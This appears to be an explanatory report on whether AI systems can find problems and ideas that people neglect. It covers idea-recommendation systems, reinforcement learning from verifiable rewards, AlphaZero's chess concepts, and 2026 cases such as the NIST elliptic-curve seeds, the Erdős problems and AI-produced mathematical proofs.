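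The share of predictions that scientists later published fell sharply as β passed zero, while the quality scores generally did not drop much until β reached about 0.4. At some settings, the predictions scored higher on average than the discoveries scientists had published. A β of 0.2 to 0.3 usually gave the best balance.

This is the best evidence so far that a system can search for neglected ideas without a person naming them. However, the quality scores are theoretical, and a drug can be close to a disease in a protein network without helping patients. The scores also rely on accepted science, so they could undervalue a good idea where accepted science is wrong. Experiments on the unpublished predictions would be a much stronger test.

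### A version for AI research

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, adapted this approach to research on language models. Distance in a network of authors didn't work in this field, because researchers publish so widely that almost any two ideas are within two steps of each other. Instead, they used a language model to break 16,068 papers into 273 recurring ideas. They trained one small model to learn which ideas tend to appear together in a paper, and another to learn which combinations suit the past work of existing authors. The system looks for sets of three ideas that get a high score from the first model and a low score from the second.

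To test it, they rebuilt everything using papers published before 2025 and ranked 1.14 million combinations. The table shows how many combinations in papers from 2025 were among the top 10,000.

| Method | All 2,424 combinations | 1,411 entirely new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 21 | 12 |
| Plausibility alone | 762 | 29 |
| Some weight on avoiding the crowd | 453 | 40 |

The system found more new combinations when it avoided the crowd, but the numbers are small, and it still missed 97 per cent of them. The test also counts an idea as a success only if people reached it within a year, so an idea that everyone would have missed for decades counts as a failure.

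The system's 300 proposals were equivalent to about 225 distinct ideas, compared with 57 for Claude Opus 4.7 when each request was separate. Asking Claude for all 300 at once raised its figure to 198, so changing the prompt was enough to get most of the gain in variety. Ten expert raters gave the system's and Claude's ideas the same average score, and random combinations scored only slightly lower. The raters saw ten ideas from each source, too few to distinguish the sources reliably.

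Starting with varied ideas may not be enough. When an automated research system developed ten of Claude's ideas into reports, the number about interpretability (how models work internally) rose from two to eight. None of the ten reports from Artiles and colleagues' system shifted toward interpretability.

Their approach also can't distinguish ideas nobody has considered from ideas researchers avoid because they are dangerous. They therefore advise against using it without a separate safety review in fields such as those with military applications.

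Another design is meant to stop AI from suggesting the same topic to everyone. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, generated several research directions for each of 95 AI researchers. They then chose one for each person, scoring each option by its fit with that person's past work, minus a penalty for resembling a direction already chosen for someone else. The average similarity between each direction and its closest match fell from 0.663 to 0.608, with almost no loss of fit as scored by a model. But every direction starts from a researcher's existing work, so a subject far from what any of them works on would remain neglected.

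### Which kinds of neglect the remedies reach

| Remedy | What it can improve | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| More weight for rare text | Knowledge | A list of languages or topics to favour |
| Separate memory | Knowledge | A question that points to the subject |
| Tuning on human answers | Raising a matter unasked | People who already raise it |
| Judge trained on experts | Ranking, by experts' current standards | Experts who recognise its merit |
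| Asking for many answers | Raising a matter unasked | A question broad enough to include it |
| Longer reasoning | Recall of some stored facts | Facts already in the weights |
| Retrieval | Knowledge, and ranking if it finds good figures | A suitable document and search |
| Attention maps | Problem choice | Publications, and a separate test of promise |

The evidence is weakest on whether these remedies correct how models rank problems. None of the trials tested whether a remedy made a model's ratings follow the size of problems more closely and the amount of discussion less closely. A developer could test this by measuring the partial correlation between ratings and discussion, controlling for problem size, before and after applying the remedy.

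Most of the remedies work only if someone already knows what to correct for. A developer who has never heard of a neglected disease won't give it more weight, recruit raters who have it, or search for its death toll. Attention maps require less prior knowledge, because a person has to choose only the field and the measure of promise, not the overlooked idea. But the maps are built from publications, and both systems can connect only things that someone has already written about, so neither could propose a treatment for a disease that no paper has described.

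## Training signals that do not come from human text

A model can learn from results as well as from writing. It can train on whether it won a game, whether its proof holds or whether its code works, and none of these depends on how often people have written about the subject. In chess, this kind of training produced ideas that some of the world's best players had missed. But people still choose most of the tasks, and no automatic check can show by itself how much a problem matters.

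### Where the feedback comes from

In self-play, a program plays games against itself and learns from the results. A proof checker is software that checks whether every step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones. A test suite runs code on many inputs and compares the results with the expected output. A simulator calculates what would happen if, for example, a robot moved its arm. Sensors and laboratory experiments measure the world directly.

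Some of these signals depend on human knowledge more than others. A chess program needs only the rules of the game to learn. A test suite reflects its author's idea of what the code should do, and a simulator includes only the processes that its designers thought to model. Sensors and experiments are the most independent source because they can produce results that nobody expected, but they are usually the slowest and most expensive.

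### How the training loop can favour a rare method

A verifiable reward is the result of an automatic check. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe how language models learn from such rewards. The process repeats three steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at each problem, typically 8 or 16.
2. The check gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
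3. Training adjusts the weights so that correct attempts become more likely and incorrect ones less likely.

A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely.

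Rewarding correct answers can make a rare method the usual one. Suppose a model uses a common method in 99 per cent of its attempts and a rare one in 1 per cent. The common method is right 10 per cent of the time and the rare one 90 per cent. In 10,000 attempts, the common method produces 990 correct answers and the rare one 90. The rare method accounts for 1 per cent of the attempts but 8.3 per cent of the correct answers.

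In the simplest version of the loop, the model learns to use each method as often as it appeared among the correct attempts. This multiplies the odds of the rare method by nine each round.

| Round | Attempts that use the rare method | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 11% |
| 1 | 8% | 17% |
| 2 | 45% | 46% |
| 3 | 88% | 80% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 89% |

Next-token prediction would have left the rare method at 1 per cent. Unlike some human raters, an automatic check gives no credit for familiarity.

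Reinforcement learning can reinforce a method only after the model has used it in an attempt. If a model uses a method in 1 per cent of attempts, the method has a 7.7 per cent chance of appearing at least once in eight attempts at a problem. That is enough if the method works on thousands of training problems, but a method that suits only one of them will probably never appear. If all eight attempts fail, their rewards are identical and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that developers can overcome this limit with a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems.

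The loop also does not promote a rare method that works only as well as the common one. If both are right 90 per cent of the time and the rare method starts with a 1 per cent share, that share stays the same on average, even if the method would teach people something new.

### Chess ideas that grandmasters had missed

Games provided the first clear evidence that a program could surpass people without learning from them. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, had first trained on human games. AlphaGo Zero (2017) started with only the rules and beat that version by 100 games to 0. AlphaZero then applied the same approach to chess. Its neural network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win, and a search uses those estimates to explore possible continuations. The network then learns from the search and the results of the games.

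AlphaZero learned chess without human games, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that its network encodes many human chess concepts. The most likely reason is that these concepts help win games.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people lacked. They treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal activity. To find one, they compared the continuation AlphaZero selected with worse ones explored in its search, and looked for a simple direction along which the selected continuation scored higher throughout.

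Most of the results were already familiar to a weaker version of AlphaZero or were useless for teaching it. The researchers dropped 97.6 per cent of the concepts at this stage. They then tested how accurately they could reconstruct each remaining concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in grandmasters' games:

novelty = reconstruction error with human games − reconstruction error with AlphaZero's games

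They kept a concept only if this difference was positive however many patterns they used, which removed another 27.1 per cent.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or explained the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
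|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before and 47 per cent after. Their scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero gave up its queen for two less valuable pieces to gain a long-term advantage. Players learn early to avoid such exchanges. Schut and colleagues suggest that people develop fixed ideas about which concepts suit which positions, while AlphaZero formed its own. If so, people had overlooked such plans despite studying chess closely for centuries.

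The experiment was small and had no comparison group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves, though players at this level already do that. Answers also counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's choice. The result is good evidence that self-play can find ideas missing from human games, but weaker evidence that people can learn those ideas from examples.

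### From games to language

David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, want AI to rely much more on this kind of learning. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), they argue that AI is moving beyond learning only from human data. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) summarises the new era as one in which systems will learn from "their own interactions and observations". If Silver and Sutton are right, the proportions of topics in human text will matter less as a larger share of training comes from experience.

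This is harder for language models than it was for AlphaZero. Yue and colleagues point out that language has vastly more possible answers than Go has possible moves. A model that started from random text would almost never earn a reward, so training has to start from a model that has already learned from human text. What that model has learned lets some attempts succeed, but it also keeps most attempts close to what people write. Training may then favour the best of the methods people have written about without finding any others.

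### New abilities or sharper old ones

The dispute over what this training adds depends on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a pass@1 of 1 per cent and a pass@256 of 92 per cent. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@*k* at a large *k* shows which problems the model can solve within a realistic number of attempts.

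Training can raise a model's pass@1 (the chance of solving a problem in one attempt) while lowering its pass@256 (the chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts). Suppose a model starts with a 10 per cent chance of solving problem A and a 2 per cent chance of solving problem B on each attempt. After training, it solves A 90 per cent of the time and never solves B. Its average pass@1 rises from 6 to 45 per cent, while its average pass@256 falls from over 99 to 50 per cent.

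Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in maths, coding and visual problems. For Qwen2.5-7B, pass@1 on new maths problems rose from 10.2 to 28.3 per cent during training, while pass@256 fell from 69.1 to 63.9 per cent. With up to 1,024 attempts at each of 30 problems from a US maths contest, the base model solved 23 and a trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On another test, the researchers read the base model's reasoning for the 25 hardest problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution to 24 of them, so its successes were not mainly lucky guesses.

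They conclude that current training makes a model more reliable at what it could already do but adds no new kinds of reasoning. Training on a stronger model's answers did expand the range of problems a model could solve.

Several studies support this view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school maths problems that a model got right only after training, and found that the base model could solve every one within 64 attempts. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changed the probabilities of a model's outputs but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

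Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the versions their training started from. A trained model can score higher by finishing more often before it runs out of tokens, by being right more often when it finishes, or by solving problems the earlier version could not. Yang counted a problem as newly solved if the earlier version finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, and subtracted the problems where the reverse happened. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four maths and physics tests. Of 144 cases where only the trained model solved a physics problem, 3.5 per cent held up when Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions.

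Eight failures is a lenient standard for calling a problem unsolvable, so the small gain is strong evidence about these models. However, their starting versions had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning or had similar training, so they may have had less to gain.

### Replies to the sharpening view

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can't raise the figure, but it can make the model stop producing other correct solutions. In their experiment, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the problems raised pass@1 from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent and cut pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

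During the same kind of training, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number stopped being solvable. When the researchers trained only on problems with no correct attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult tests. The model could still learn from these problems because this version of the training loop penalised wrong attempts even when none was right. The fall in pass@256 therefore reflects how developers usually allocate training and does not prove that training cannot add abilities.

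In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found clearer gains from longer training. They trained a small model on an artificial system of rules for shortening strings of letters. One rule might replace "ae" with "c" and another "bc" with "a". The model had to reduce long strings to a single letter and was rewarded only for the right final letter. Many problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within the 256-token limit.

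At first the model got better at applying single rules. After about 5,000 rounds of training, it began to combine them, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a". By about 12,500 rounds, it used these combined steps more often than single rules. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 17.5 per cent of a test set and none of the problems in the two hardest groups, while the trained model could reliably solve hard problems within 16 attempts. Training only on the model's own successes improved it faster at first but levelled off, partly because the model also copied invalid shortcuts that happened to end in the right letter. GRPO reduced shortcuts that were more common in failed attempts than in successful ones.

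Abdulsalam and colleagues found similar gains in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, at simplifying logical circuits. But the 256-token limit helped define the hardest problems in the artificial task. The new combined steps were built from old ones, and the base model may have learned every rule it needed but lacked room to apply them. Yang would count that partly as a failure to finish.

"Sharpening" and "new ability" may therefore describe the same process. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model that becomes more reliable at single steps can complete long chains that used to fail. If a model succeeds at each of ten steps half the time, it completes the whole chain about once in 1,000 attempts. If it succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time, it completes the chain about 60 per cent of the time, without having learned any new step.

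The training objective matters too. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with a different objective solved every contest problem that the base model and a GRPO-trained version had solved, plus three more. Three problems are too few to show how large the benefit is.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) best explains why results differ. In its controlled tests, reinforcement learning added abilities only when the pre-training text had covered the task thinly and the reinforcement learning problems were at the edge of what the model could do. School maths does not meet the first condition, because models have already read so much of it.

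This is encouraging for neglected subjects, since models have room to improve where coverage is thin. Subjects missing from the text altogether are harder, because a model can't earn its first reward without at least the basic steps. Training can also remove correct but uncommon solutions, which would add to the convergence caused by other kinds of post-training. Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, so far larger-scale training might give different results.

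### What people still choose

A proof checker accepts any correct proof, whether its method is new or comes from a textbook. Its verdict doesn't depend on popular opinion, but someone still has to supply the theorem. Most of the mathematical proofs that AI produced in 2026 answered questions that people had posed years or decades earlier.

The training problems behind today's reasoning models follow human interests closely. All 20 models that Yang studied had trained on competition maths. In nearly every case where the developers disclosed the mix, physics made up at most about 1 per cent of the training problems. Training on maths did make the models somewhat more reliable in physics, so a skill can spread beyond its original subject, but that does not mean a model will start to ask questions that nobody assigned.

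Self-play reduces the dependence on people to choose training problems, because each game creates new positions to solve. AlphaZero did not need a person to choose its chess problems, but people had invented chess and DeepMind chose to work on it.

The time needed to check answers narrows the choice of training problems further. In one training run by Yue and colleagues, the model made eight attempts at each of 128 problems in every step, and the run lasted 450 steps, so 460,800 answers had to be checked. A computer can check that many maths answers quickly, but a laboratory that ran 100 experiments a day would need over 12 years to test as many. Developers therefore have good reason to train on maths and code, even if other problems matter more.

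A simulator can replace some experiments, and its results do not come from text, but they can still omit whatever its designers never considered. For example, a ferry simulator will show the danger of overcrowding only if its designers let the number of passengers vary.

Sensors and trials are also unevenly distributed. An air-quality monitor gives the same reading whether or not newspapers cover pollution, but only where someone has installed it. A clinical trial can show that a drug works even if everyone expected it to fail, but a sponsor first has to choose which disease to study. Hao and colleagues found that the availability of data strongly influenced where scientists used AI. A system that learned from existing measurements might therefore concentrate on the same well-studied subjects.

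### Whether any signal can measure importance

A factual check can confirm how many people died from a disease, but not how much a death should count compared with years of pain. Training on such checks could still help a model get the number of deaths right, which may be enough to correct some of the neglect it inherits from human text.

Mortality data are the simplest candidate for such a signal. A developer could ask a model to rank causes of death, compare the ranking with official figures and reinforce accurate answers. A model that ranked floods above asthma, as participants in a 1978 study did, would receive less reward no matter how often its training text mentioned floods. But many poorer countries register only some of their deaths, so statisticians estimate the rest, and a model trained to match those estimates would also learn their errors. Mortality data also exclude suffering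 that doesn't cause death.

Satellite images avoid part of this problem because they cover places that few reporters visit. Public satellites photograph most land every few days in enough detail to show a large flood or a burned forest. They can't show most diseases or abuse inside a home. Customers' orders also often determine which places are photographed in the most detail.

Even if images covered everything, they would not measure importance neutrally. A model trained to predict them would give more weight to places with more land, so the Sahara would count for more than all the world's cities. Changing the signal replaces the proportions of human text with different ones, and people have to decide which better reflect what matters.

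Forecasting has the advantage that the answer doesn't exist when the model gives its prediction, so the model can't copy it from human writing. One common measure is the Brier score:

score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

A model can be trained to forecast events using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability it gives an event and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. If a cholera outbreak happens, a model that gave it a 70 per cent chance scores 0.09, while one that gave it 5 per cent scores 0.90. This rewards a model for forecasting a growing danger before newspapers report it.

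Rare disasters provide much less feedback. Suppose a ferry has a 0.1 per cent chance of sinking in a given year. A model that puts the chance at 1 per cent is wrong by a factor of ten, but its average score is only 0.00008 worse than a perfect forecaster's. Training would require records from a very large number of ferries to correct this error. Someone also has to ask about the ferry and record whether it sank.

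Developers could make the choice of questions less dependent on human attention by generating questions automatically from every combination of country and cause of death in a database. They could also ask a model to name, without giving it a list, the ten combinations in which deaths will rise most, then check its answers a year later. This would reward the model for raising overlooked problems without being asked about them. Developers would still have to choose deaths as the measure, and the model could not be rewarded for identifying a cause of death missing from the database.

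## Reported cases in which AI found what people had missed

AI systems have found explanations, algorithms and proofs that people had missed, and some of their answers contradicted what most experts believed. But in the best-documented cases, people had already chosen the question. These cases are good evidence that AI can overcome human habits when it works on a problem it is given, but weak evidence that it would notice a problem people neglect.

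### The claim and the counterclaim

There are several reasons to expect AI to notice what people miss. A model has learned from more fields than any person could study, so it may link facts that specialists in different fields have not connected, as Don Swanson did when he linked fish oil to Raynaud's disorder. It can also check hundreds of dull cases without tiring, and it is cheap enough to use on questions that no expert has time for.

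It may also make different mistakes from people. Suppose an expert and a model each miss a share *m* of the flaws in a set of designs, and *r* is the correlation between their misses. Then

share missed by both = *m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

If the expert and the model each miss 20 per cent of cases and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 4 per cent. If the correlation between their misses, *r*, is 0.5, both miss 12 per cent. If the model misses exactly what the expert misses, *r* is 1 and the model finds nothing new.

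The opposing argument is that *r* will be high, because a model trained on human writing repeats what people wrote and omits what they left out. Kerche and colleagues make this argument about regional bias. Bao and colleagues found an example in science, where models proposed "no effect" hypotheses even less often than people did.

Both arguments could be right, because a model could find an overlooked answer to a well-known question even if its output never included questions that people had overlooked.

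### The seeds of the US elliptic curves

The clearest case of an overlooked answer concerns ECDSA, a widely used standard for digital signatures, which prove that a message came from the holder of a secret key. It relies on curves with equations of the form

*y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b*

in arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime. The US standards agency NIST adopted five such curves in 2000. For each one, it published a 160-bit number called a seed and derived *b* from a hash of the seed. A hash scrambles its input unpredictably, so nobody could have picked *b* directly. But a designer could have tried many seeds and kept one that gave a secretly weak curve. As Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts, the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without any explanation.

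The best lead was a recollection that Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, had hashed a joke phrase, perhaps something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas died in 2023. That year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 for the answer, or triple that if the winner gave it to charity. His announcement, *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, called the task a "password cracking challenge", which suggested guessing phrases. *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) reports that people who followed the rumour, including Anthropic employees, found nothing.

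In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude. The employee did not mention the joke phrase, as Faridi (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, and Claude had the answer in under 30 minutes. Owen describes the main steps:

1. Claude guessed that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator of the 1990s, and wrote a program to look for traces of one.
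2. In some seeds, the first bit of every 32-bit block was zero, which would happen by chance once in 5,810 times. A common generator called lrand48 produces 31-bit numbers, which would leave that bit empty.
3. The program behind the five NIST seeds had kept fewer bits of each number, so Claude used a standard algebraic method, lattice reduction, to work out the generator's full internal state.
4. Claude then ran the generator backwards to its starting point, which turned out to be a clock reading.

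Running it backwards is possible because the generator follows a simple rule:

next state = (25,214,903,917 × state + 11) mod 2⁴⁸

Anyone who knows one state can calculate all the later ones and, by reversing the arithmetic, all the earlier ones. For the curve P-256, the program started from the time 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the published seed was the 1,842nd candidate it produced.

Coincidence can't explain the match. The generator has about 4 billion possible clock readings, and even 10,000 candidate seeds from each would give only about 4 × 10¹³ seeds, out of 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible 160-bit numbers. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed the result with an independently written program.

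The discovery also makes a hidden weakness much less plausible. Valsorda mentions a theoretical attack that relied on a choice among about 2⁷⁰ seeds. If the NSA had been free to pick any second in 1997 and 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it would have had only about a billion options, roughly a trillion times fewer. Some details remain unexplained, such as why the program skipped about half of the candidates that seem suitable.

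This case counts against the idea that models always repeat shared human errors. Articles about the joke phrase had been public for years, so Claude had probably learned the story, yet it tested a different explanation. The methods were standard, so the hard part for people may have been doubting the recollection. But the prompt didn't mention the phrase, which may have helped a great deal. Anthropic could test this by giving Claude the problem many times, with and without the rumour, and counting how often it starts by guessing phrases.

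The seeds already had a bounty on them and had been under suspicion for a quarter-century, so Claude didn't have to notice that they were worth investigating. The same is true of the algorithms in a related case from July. In Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), researchers used Claude to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a new signature scheme, and a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The AES attack is better evidence that Claude can find what many experts missed, because cryptographers have studied AES for over two decades.

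### Obscurity and difficulty in the Erdős problems

The problems of Paul Erdős are a better test of what abundant attention can achieve, because many of them had been largely forgotten. Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed more than a thousand questions in his papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Bloom hoped that modern methods would solve the obscure ones and leave a core of difficult ones.

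In many early successes, AI found existing solutions that were obscure. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) explains that solutions were as scattered as the problems, so a problem listed as open might have been solved decades earlier. After ChatGPT pointed the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney to one such solution, Sawhney and Mark Sellke used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems. These finds were useful and drew attention to neglected work, but the mathematics was not new.

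People can mistake the rediscovery of an old solution for a new one. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto announced that GPT-5.2 had solved Problem 333. Within hours, another user of Bloom's site pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in 1977. Barreto and Liam Price then used the model to solve Problem 728, for which nobody could find an earlier solution.

Published success rates also need care. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 problems marked "open". The model solved four and found existing solutions to nine others. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proofs, because it mixes new solutions with old ones and some of the 700 may not have been open. In May another DeepMind team reported that an agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems, or 2.5 per cent, for a few hundred dollars per problem.

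Mathematicians' descriptions of how hard the AI-solved problems were changed quickly. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told the research group Epoch AI that the open problems AI had solved by then were about as hard as the easier or middling questions at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In February 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao still described the Erdős problems solved by AI as "easier", according to the Rényi Institute's *Terence Tao on the Enduring Relevance of Erdős Problems* (2026).

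That description was out of date by May, when an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture on the unit distance problem. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows barely faster than *n*. Mathematicians generally believed him, but the model found a counterexample using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, wrote that a human paper with this result would have deserved acceptance by a leading journal "without any hesitation".

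The Erdős problems therefore support the claim that AI makes it easier to give neglected problems attention. Quanta Magazine reports that, before the unit distance result, most of the new solutions had come from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models, which surprised Bloom. But Erdős had posed the questions, and Bloom had gathered them, worked out what the ambiguous ones meant and published the list. Without it, the companies would have had no convenient set of forgotten problems to work through.

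Checking the answers also takes human attention. Bloom complains about 100- to 200-page papers that AI has written and checked and that no person will read. If answers become easy to produce while expert readers remain scarce, people may neglect solutions instead of unsolved problems. Computer-checked proofs reduce this risk but don't remove it.

One habit of GPT-5.2 looks more like inheritance. Barreto and Price found that the model made little progress if they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier. A likely reason is that human writing about open problems seldom contains solutions, and the word "open" led the model to produce similar text. If so, the model had learned people's expectation of failure along with their mathematics, and rewording the prompt was enough to avoid it.

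### New methods and unpopular answers

In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster way to find a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Earlier methods either made random choices or took longer by a factor that stays below five for any network that could exist. Computer scientists had tried for decades to remove that factor without randomness. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Their role was to check, simplify and explain those ideas.

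Aaronson, a computer scientist, also describes proofs from Anthropic and OpenAI that VP and VNP are different, a conjecture about which algebraic formulas are easy to compute. A research programme called geometric complexity theory had aimed at a central part of this question. The new proofs took a more direct route that ended with diagonalisation, one of the oldest techniques in the field. People knew the technique but had not seen how to make it work for this problem.

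Matrix multiplication is a better test of whether a model just follows expert opinion. The time needed to multiply two *n* × *n* tables of numbers grows as a power of *n*. With the schoolbook method the power is 3, so doubling *n* takes eight times as long. The lowest possible power is called ω. Many computer scientists were extremely confident that ω was 2, although Aaronson was not. He reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that OpenAI proved it is exactly 9/4, which means that doubling *n* takes about 4.8 times as long.

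A model that could only repeat the majority view would not have proved this result or disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. But verifiable rewards make it easier for a model to depart from popular belief in mathematics than on a question such as which disease matters most. Surprising refutations also attract more notice than expected results. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a review of papers that made substantial use of AI, found that among fully resolved open problems, proofs of the original conjecture outnumbered disproofs.

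Some of the methods look strange even to specialists. In October OpenAI published 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, called the proof's central construction "some alien craziness" in a message quoted by Aaronson (2026) in *The Mathocalypse*, but thought there might be a proof based on a more natural one. This was a first reaction to a badly written proof, so the construction may seem less strange as people work through it. The reaction still suggests that a model can try approaches that experts would not.

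### Who chose the problems

The two most famous results of 2026, on the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, are the least informative about neglect, because few mathematical questions have received more human attention. The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and the Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven problems, including these two.

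People also helped choose the approach. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who released the Riemann proof in November, describes guiding Claude until it "far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz reported that month in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. For Navier–Stokes, Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to show that a smooth outside force can make a fluid's speed infinite. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

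On 9 September, the day after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a warning from Tao that "even the rumor of someone working on a problem" can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first. Tao fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas. Such a race adds attention to problems that already have it. The VP and VNP proofs fit this pattern, since Anthropic and OpenAI released theirs on the same day.

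*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* found 717 cases in which papers had applied AI to a named open problem. These cases were highly concentrated in the fields where mathematicians already use AI most. Thirty-six of the problems dated from 2026, but the date doesn't show whether a person or an AI system posed them.

None of the cases above clearly shows a system raising a neglected problem unasked. The closest may be a by-product of the work on elliptic curves. Besides the seeds, Claude traced the base points of six curves, the fixed points from which users calculate their public keys, to another piece of 1990s software. Nobody had explained a NIST base point before. If Claude did this unasked, it would be a small example of an AI choosing its own problem, though the new question was very close to the assigned one. Tests of AI research agents are less encouraging, since agents that picked their own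 topics covered far fewer tasks than human papers did.

### Missing failures and the effect of fame

Case reports rarely include the number of failed attempts. The story of the seeds describes one success, so readers can't tell whether Claude solved every historical puzzle that Anthropic tried or only one in a thousand. The figure of 9 out of 353 Erdős problems is more informative because DeepMind also counted the failures. But it covers only problems that someone had already translated into formal logic, so it may not apply to the rest of Bloom's list.

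People are also more likely to hear about AI's successes when the subject is famous. The seeds made news because they involved the NSA and a possible backdoor, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would make news whoever found it. If an AI system noticed the danger of overcrowded ferries in West Africa, there would be no prize for the finding and perhaps no specialist to read the report. The warning could be correct and still go unrecorded, so a shortage of such stories is weak evidence that AI never raises neglected problems.

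A planned trial could avoid both difficulties. Researchers would ask an AI system which problems in a field deserve more attention, without giving it a list to choose from, and publish all its answers before anyone investigated them. They would then investigate a random sample of the answers alongside problems chosen by experts, and report every result, including the problems that led nowhere.
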